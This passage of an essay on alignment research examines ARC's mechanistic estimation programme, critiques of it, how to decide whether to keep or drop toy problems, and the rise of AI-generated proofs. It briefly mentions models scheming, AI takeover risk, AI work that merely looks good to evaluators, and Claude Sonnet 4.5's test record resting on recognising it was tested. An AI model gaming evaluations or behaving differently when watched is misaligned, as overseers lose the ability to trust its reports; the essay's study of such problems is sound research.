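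The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden values, takes in ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what several of its neurons do. Two of them add up to the maximum so far. Given 3, 5 and 2, the first holds 0, 3 and 5 in turn and the second holds 3, 2 and 0, so their sums are 3, 5 and 5. Three others help calculate the maximum when one entry is left out. This is useful because leaving out 5 lowers the maximum to 3, the second-largest number, while leaving out either of the others doesn't change it. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that has 22 hidden values and is right 99% of the time.

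But ARC could not turn this understanding into an estimate of 95.3%. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that can't be described simply, and the approximations get worse for the more complicated neurons. By ARC's standard the explanation is incomplete because it does not account for the network's mistakes, which a safety estimate has to predict, though an interpretability researcher might reasonably say that the main mechanism is clear.

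ARC challenged others to match sampling on this network. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, a commenter claimed to have calculated the network's accuracy from its weights as 0.953019, exactly equal to a sampled value, and offered to show ARC the private code. The exact match is a reason for doubt, because a sampled value has random error and an independent calculation would normally differ from it slightly. The match suggests that both numbers came from the same samples. In the same discussion, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo models would still be a huge milestone. No confirmed solution seems to have appeared since.

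### From random networks to trained ones

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the programme to a proof by induction. Training starts from random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights. Most of the work needed to get from random networks to a deployed model remains to be done.

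| Step | Status | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Wide random networks with polynomial activations | proved | beats sampling at any fixed depth once the network is wide enough |
| Wide random networks with ReLU | tried | beats sampling at small depths |
| Very deep or narrow random networks | tried | unknown whether any mechanistic method can match sampling |
| Two-layer networks with only the second layer trained | tried | substantial progress on paper by 2025, no full solution |
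| Tiny networks with every layer trained | tried | explained by hand up to 32 parameters |
| Large trained networks, explained automatically | barely begun | no method |
| Inputs known only from real data | barely begun | simple cases worked out on paper |

The Alignment Research Center has also developed fairly general methods for other random problems, such as estimating how often random inputs satisfy a random list of logical conditions. Before that, its researchers worked on small trained language models. According to *Low probability estimation*, an October 2025 talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used the models' internals beat plain sampling at estimating rare outputs. ARC then made a sensible retreat to random networks, because it could prove things about them, but these networks lack the structure that models learn in training.

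Cumulant propagation relies on the structure it leaves out being unimportant. In a wide random network, high-order cumulants are small, so dropping them adds little error. Training can make a few of them large, and the algorithm has no way to tell which ones. ARC suspects that the explanation π could identify them, perhaps by describing a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. For AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight. But recovering the weights from that short description would mean repeating all of training, so a practical explanation would need longer descriptions that take less time to use.

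The ARC overview describes these ideas as half-baked. Its author knows of no non-trivial problem involving learned structure that ARC fully understands, and writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Another difficulty comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could be scrambled like this, nobody could explain them afterwards, so ARC wants to record each piece of structure as training creates it. A developer who would otherwise only fine-tune an older model would then have to train a new one from scratch.

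A method for trained networks also does not strictly have to work on random ones. A method that updates its explanation from the first training step must begin with an explanation of the randomly initialized network, but another method might exploit learned structure directly and do badly on random weights. ARC's results on random networks are therefore strong evidence that deduction can beat sampling for some networks, but rather weak evidence that it will do so for a language model.

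Real data add a different problem, because nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for relationship advice. ARC therefore learns about the inputs from samples and analyses only the model mechanistically. Training may have selected the model to look good to people, but the inputs were not selected to mislead anyone. Suppose inputs follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0, and a model fails whenever an input exceeds 3. The true failure rate is 0.135%, so 100 samples have an 87% chance of containing no failure. But the same samples locate the mean to within about 0.1, which puts the failure rate between roughly 0.10% and 0.19%. The weak point is the assumption that inputs still follow the bell curve at 3 and beyond, where there are hardly any data to check it.

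### Facts that come from outside the network

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, had already argued that the programme would fail on real data. A language model given "Barack" will usually predict "Obama". The reason lies in American politics, outside the network, so an explanation of the network has to accept this pattern as a brute fact about the data. But if explanations may contain brute facts, someone could also accept "the model behaves well whenever we test it" as one, and would then learn nothing about deception from the explanation.

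Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide how much of the world an explanation of a model should cover. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but have no theory connecting the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards, but a search for such explanations could use all its compute on physics the model never learned and never get to the model's deception. Matolcsi complained that ARC kept deferring its hardest questions until it had solved empirical regularities, while making no real progress on the regularities. Networks like those in AlgZoo avoid the issue because everything about them is a mathematical fact. Matolcsi put the ambitious plan's chance of success at about zero, compared with the 10–20% that colleagues usually gave, though a useful technique might still come out of the work, as sparse autoencoders came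 out of interpretability.

One defender replied that ordinary training faces the same problem and solves it. Nobody specifies which facts a language model should memorise and which it should derive from a general rule, yet training it to reduce prediction error produces a workable balance. A search for explanations might find a similar balance if it ran alongside training. This is only partly reassuring, because a model can predict well while scheming, whereas the explanations would have to expose scheming every time.

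Hilton first responded that the best case for ARC did not depend on the complete plan, because a formal framework for explaining neural networks would probably be useful for something even if its details changed. After more thought, he conceded that Matolcsi was basically right and that no realistic use in alignment could avoid empirical regularities, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The only exception he and his colleagues could find was a case where both the inputs and the catastrophe have exact mathematical definitions, and they did not find it very compelling. Hilton still preferred to work out explanations first, because that would make the data question more concrete, but he agreed that ARC should give the data question some attention in parallel.

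After about three months at ARC in 2024, Dmitry Vaintrob thought it was trying to merge logic and statistics even though the two had no deep connection. A conversation with Scott Aaronson in 2025 persuaded him otherwise. A circuit may output 1 unusually often for a statistical reason, such as having more OR gates than AND gates in its final layer, or always output 0 for a logical reason, such as searching for counterexamples to a true theorem. A theory of why circuits behave surprisingly would need to cover both. Vaintrob still expected cryptography and the limits of logic to defeat the most general version of such a theory, and did not think ARC yet had results exciting enough to justify its approach.

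In 2026 Christiano returned to Matolcsi's objection and said that ARC no longer planned to treat any fact about a computation as brute. ARC had once been willing to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact, which made it hard to say why "the model tells the truth" should not be accepted the same way. It now wants to derive how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen, and to treat only facts about the outside data as brute. Among those, it would prefer the simplest. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters to state, while "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.

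This draws a much clearer line than ARC had in 2025, but Christiano acknowledged that it makes the earlier steps more ambitious, and nobody has tested it on a model trained on real data. As far as the public record shows, Matolcsi has not rejoined ARC or revised the objection. He replied only that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with the new answer.

### Christiano's odds

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and considered ARC's approach the most promising single backup. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before such AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals were to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend them to real data, and use them to answer questions that can't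 be answered by sampling. Including smaller benefits, he guessed that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

The 10% figure depends on two assumptions. The first, which Christiano thinks is very likely true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. His evidence for the second is that mathematicians have both found and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand. If gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, can find their complicated behaviours, perhaps it can find the explanations too.

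AlgZoo gives reason to doubt that second bet. Training a network with 432 parameters takes little compute, yet several researchers put substantial effort into explaining one and did not succeed. However, they worked largely by hand, and the bet concerns an automatic search that nobody has built. The mathematical record may also make the hypothesis look stronger than it is, since a pattern simple enough for a person to notice is probably easier to explain than one that only a search over millions of parameters would find.

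Christiano also said that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. He is prepared to give up on any method that does not scale as well as training. Four months after he said this, ARC does not seem to have announced a mechanistic method that matches sampling on fully trained networks, even ones as small as those in AlgZoo.

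## Deciding whether to keep, change or drop the problem

On 4 December 2026 ARC largely gave up one of its own toy problems. It had never managed to define "mechanistic" formally, and some of its researchers hoped to replace the word with a property that a computer could check. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) explains their conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling. After *n* runs, sampling has an expected squared error of V/*n*, where V is the variance of the output. Added up over all *n*, this is V(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. An error that falls a little faster, such as 1/(*n*(ln *n*)²), has a finite total. They conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite total.

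Hilton and colleagues found estimators like this for several kinds of problem. After about six months, just as they were about to publish, an internal OpenAI model constructed a counterexample to a formal version of the conjecture. They verified the counterexample in Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, and now think the conjecture itself is very likely false.

A finite total was also an imperfect stand-in for "mechanistic", because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which evaluate a function at evenly spread points instead of random ones, often achieve it too. For example, estimating the average of *f*(*x*) = *x* between 0 and 1 from its values at 0, 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on gives an error of 1/(2*n*), so the squared errors over all *n* add up to about 0.41. But the method assumes that the function behaves between the points much as it does at them, and ARC wants to avoid assumptions of that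 kind.

Hilton and colleagues worked on the conjecture for about a person-year, which they call a strategic mistake even given what they knew beforehand. They lowered their confidence in the matching sampling principle only slightly, since the counterexample does not apply to it. A counterexample makes it fairly easy to decide whether to keep, change or drop a problem. More often, a toy problem stays unsolved, or somebody solves it without apparent progress on the target problem, and researchers have to rely on weaker evidence.

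### Five warning signs

Researchers may keep postponing the hard questions by leaving them to a part of the target problem that the toy problem lacks. Matolcsi complained that this happened at ARC, where the postponed part was real data. Most of the published proofs concern the estimator, which is one part of the method ARC hopes to build. Researchers have to start somewhere, and they may need to answer the earlier questions before they can state the later ones precisely. That excuse is more convincing if somebody is already working on the postponed part, as Hilton agreed somebody should.

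A trivial solution is also a bad sign, such as the handwritten rule that solves the off-switch gridworld. It may only mean that the problem statement is missing a requirement. The matching sampling principle was trivially true until ARC required one explanation to cover many contexts, which made it a better problem. If every revised version also has a trivial solution, the researchers probably have not yet captured what they care about.

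New papers sometimes extend a toy problem in directions the target does not need, as Google DeepMind's 2024 work on more accurate autoencoders did. An indirect approach can still be worthwhile if the direct one is not working, and ARC retreated from small language models to random networks for a reason of this kind. One way to check whether recent work is bringing the toy problem closer to the target is to count how many of the originally listed omissions the last few papers have restored.

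The measure of success may shift after each result. The five-term wormhole team answered its critics by saying that only the moment of teleportation mattered. That could be right, but it would have been more persuasive if the team had said so before the criticism. But people also learn what to measure as they work. In 2025 ARC adopted the goal of outperforming sampling because it was more concrete than earlier goals and closer to useful applications. A change of measure is suspicious when it makes failure harder to notice, and ARC's change made it easier.

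Finally, there may be no outcome that would count against the problem. MIRI came close to this when it discounted unfavourable reviews in advance. Researchers who are still looking for the right concepts often cannot predict much, but a problem meant to supply concepts can still fail, for instance if nobody outside the original group has used its concepts after ten years.

All of these warning signs also appear in good research, so seeing one is a reason to run a test but not enough reason to stop.

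### Four decisions

The most useful test is a transfer test, which checks whether a result about the toy problem also holds for something closer to the target. Its outcome points to one of four decisions.

| What the tests show | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The result transfers | Keep the problem | the vacuum formula for iron balls |
| It fails, and somebody can name the missing feature | Restore the feature | a second dimension in Ising's model |
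| It fails and nobody can repair it, but the ideas are useful elsewhere | Treat it as a source of concepts | sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind |
| It fails, and nobody uses the ideas | Drop the problem | Demski's loss of interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem |

Restoring a missing feature is worth trying before anything more drastic, because the problem may look hopeless because that feature is missing. A team can always find another feature to restore, so it should decide in advance how many attempts to make. It should also stop citing any earlier result that no longer holds after the change.

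Researchers who turn a proposed solution into a source of concepts have to withdraw the claim that it is a solution. *The Plan*, a 2025 research update on natural latents, does this openly. Natural latents are, roughly, variables that observers with different models of the world can be expected to share. The team focused mainly on them in 2023 and 2024, then described them as a "foothold" and moved on to look for the next one. ARC has done something similar with finite totals. It no longer treats them as a possible definition of "mechanistic", but still sometimes gives them to AI systems as a goal when searching for new estimators.

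Someone who drops a problem should publish what worked, what failed and what would justify starting again. Hilton and colleagues released their unfinished paper in roughly its original form, along with the counterexample, so others can use the estimators without repeating the year's work.

### How far a failed test should move the estimate

Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that its toy problem is relevant to the target. It gives a transfer test a 70% chance of succeeding if the problem is relevant and a 20% chance if it is not. The chance of failure is therefore 30% or 80%, respectively, so each failure multiplies the odds of relevance by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The odds start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Two independent failures reduce them to 0.43 × 0.375² ≈ 0.06, which is a probability of about 6%.

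A weaker test might succeed with probability 0.5 if the problem is relevant and 0.4 if it is not.

| Probability that the problem is relevant | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 30% | 30% |
| After one success | 60% | 35% |
| After one failure | 14% | 26% |
| After two independent failures | 6% | 23% |

It would take eleven independent failures of the weak test to lower the estimate as far as two failures of the strong one. Researchers can therefore collect disappointing results for years and still have little reason to change their minds, if even a relevant problem could easily have failed each test.

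After a test fails, teams are tempted to decide that it was weak. If this team concludes in hindsight that even a relevant problem had only a 0.4 chance of success, its estimate that the problem is relevant is 19% after two failures instead of 6%. The lower chance may be correct, but readers can judge the revision only if the team wrote down its original figure of 0.7 before the tests.

The failures also have to be independent. If both tests use the same badly trained autoencoder, defects that caused the first failure would probably cause the second too, so the estimate should stay near 14%. A different tool, model or research group would make the second test more informative.

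People who start from different estimates can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Someone who started at 80% would be at 36% after two failures of the strong test, and could reasonably keep working when the rest of the team wanted to stop.

Even a 6% chance that the problem is relevant may justify a small effort. Suppose that, if the problem is relevant, the first researcher on it does 30 times as much good as one working on the next best thing, the second does half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. At a probability of 30%, the first researcher's expected benefit is 0.3 × 30 = 9, and the ninth researcher breaks even at 9/9 = 1. At 6%, the first researcher's expected benefit is about 1.7 and the second's is 0.85, so the team should shrink from nine people to one. This fits Dewey's recommendation to keep funding MIRI's theoretical work despite his low estimate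 of its chances.

The figure of 30 is invented, and it matters as much as the probability does. A large enough imaginary benefit could justify working on anything, so the benefit needs an argument too.

### The case for persisting

Basic research often becomes useful late and in ways nobody planned. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration posted by Tao (2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal note that some mathematical ideas become widely used tools only decades or centuries later. In physics, about fifty years passed between Lenz's suggestion of the Ising model and the theory that explained why such a crude model could be right about real magnets and fluids.

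The procedure above would probably have led researchers to change Ising's model rather than drop it. Its prediction about iron was wrong, but the model was a one-dimensional chain and obviously lacked two dimensions, so the natural decision was to add one, as Peierls did. A rule that dropped every toy problem after its first wrong prediction would have lost a great deal.

People remember Ising's model because it succeeded, so examples like it are subject to survivorship bias. If 200 equally promising toy problems had been available in the 1920s and ten had succeeded, the success rate would be 5%, but a reader who knew only about those ten couldn't work that out. To estimate the rate fairly, we would need a list of problems made before anyone knew how they turned out. Dewey's unsuccessful search for practical uses of ideal theories of reasoning comes a little closer to that because he looked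 at such theories as a class, but the class is small and its members could still prove useful.

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares AI with the steam engine, another popular example, and argues that people needed a scientific understanding of the engines to prevent disasters. Thomas Newcomen built a practical engine in 1712, and Sadi Carnot published a general theory in 1824. Carnot wrongly treated heat as an indestructible fluid, yet he found the correct limit on an engine's efficiency. His success supports studying idealised machines. But engineers had real engines to measure throughout those 112 years, and their mistakes, though often fatal, did only local damage, so others could learn from them.

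Alignment researchers may have much less time. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, says superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. According to its founding announcement, no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train the largest models, and doing so within two or three years would be immensely difficult.

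Suppose a relevant line of theory is equally likely to succeed at any time in the next fifty years. If only three years remain, the chance that it succeeds in time is 3/50, or 6%. If AI made the work ten times faster, researchers could do thirty years of work in those three years, and the chance would rise to 60%.

Short timelines can also be a reason to work on theory. Resolution argues that most of the methods AI companies use are reactive, meaning that they work but give no principled way to predict when they will fail. If the next systems differ greatly from current ones, experience with current systems could stop being a guide when it is most needed. Theory would then be valuable if it were ready in time, which depends on how much of the work AI can speed up.

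### When AI supplies the proofs

AI has already made proofs much easier to produce. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on 6 October 2026, some with Lean versions, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that humans seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs yet. Later that month, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 478* that AI agents at Resolution had formalised resolution of singularities, a difficult theorem in geometry on which the nonprofit's theory of learning relies. Following a 112-page plan that a researcher had prepared with AI help, the agents produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, for an estimated $135,000. In early December, Bhatt and Kollár (2026) posted *Resolutions*, a page with 4.5 million lines of Lean from an anonymous sender, which prove harder versions of the same theorem. Their computer took several days to check the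 code, and by then they had only glanced at the explanations, which a language model had written.

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but the course notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* point out that it cannot check whether the statement means what the mathematician intended. A toy problem raises the further question of whether the intended statement bears on the target. For example, Lean could verify that a robot in the off-switch game never loses by deferring to a rational human. The proof would be correct, but it would not cover a robot with a sign error in its reward.

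A person who solves a toy problem by hand usually learns which assumptions the solution needs. When an AI generates the proof, somebody has to work out those assumptions afterwards. Hilton and colleagues had to study their counterexample until they were confident that it showed a fundamental obstacle and didn't just exploit a loophole in the wording. If an AI system solves 100 toy problems in a week and a researcher needs two days to judge the relevance of each, the week's output takes 200 working days to assess.

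In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. People often check conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, which he considers a rather weak check. Alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good. They also have more reason to trust a human colleague's effort than an AI system's, since the AI may have learned to produce work that merely looks good to an evaluator. The linking argument is mostly conceptual, so it is among the work that is hardest to automate safely.

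Carlsmith hopes that AI systems can do much of the easily checked research first, and that people can use the results to evaluate the rest. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some support for the first part. In the experiment, AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, for which public benchmarks already exist. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours, and they also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The experiment left out problems like eliciting latent knowledge, where no benchmark can be used to settle who is right. A deception benchmark is also a simplified problem that needs a linking argument, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect record on alignment tests depended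 largely on recognising that it was being tested.

Mathematicians are having a related argument. The Fields medallists' declaration accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argue that famous problems served as landmarks because nobody could solve one without new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. Producing true-or-false answers rapidly could, in their view, damage that process. The mathematician Timothy Nguyen disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argues that standards of understanding have always changed, that some human proofs already exceed what any one mathematician can absorb, and that groups of people can interpret AI proofs after they are produced.

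Nguyen may well be right about mathematics, where a theorem stays true however long it takes people to understand it. But the solution to a toy problem in alignment is useful only if somebody works out in time what it implies for real systems. The medallists' worry is therefore more serious in alignment than in most of pure mathematics.

When AI systems can produce proofs with little human effort, it is also easier to decide whether to keep or drop a problem. A team can ask an AI system to refute a conjecture before working on it for a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now think they should have foreseen that AI would soon have a good chance of settling their conjecture, and ARC has moved effort towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure. AI can also help restore features that a toy problem omits. Restoring ten features one at a time and in every pair takes 55 variants, which few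 people would work through by hand but an AI system might finish in a day. If the conclusion reverses in several variants, the team learns early where the argument linking the toy problem to the real one is weak.

The effort saved should go into definitions. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and it expects to rely on experienced people to decide which theorems are worth proving. It also concedes that "our theories and proofs will be toy", so an experiment can increase confidence even in a formally verified result. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, favour large-scale formalisation but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage. The same could happen in alignment if a shared library contained a poor definition of "honest". AI systems could quickly prove hundreds of theorems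 from it, and all of them would need rechecking once somebody noticed the mistake.
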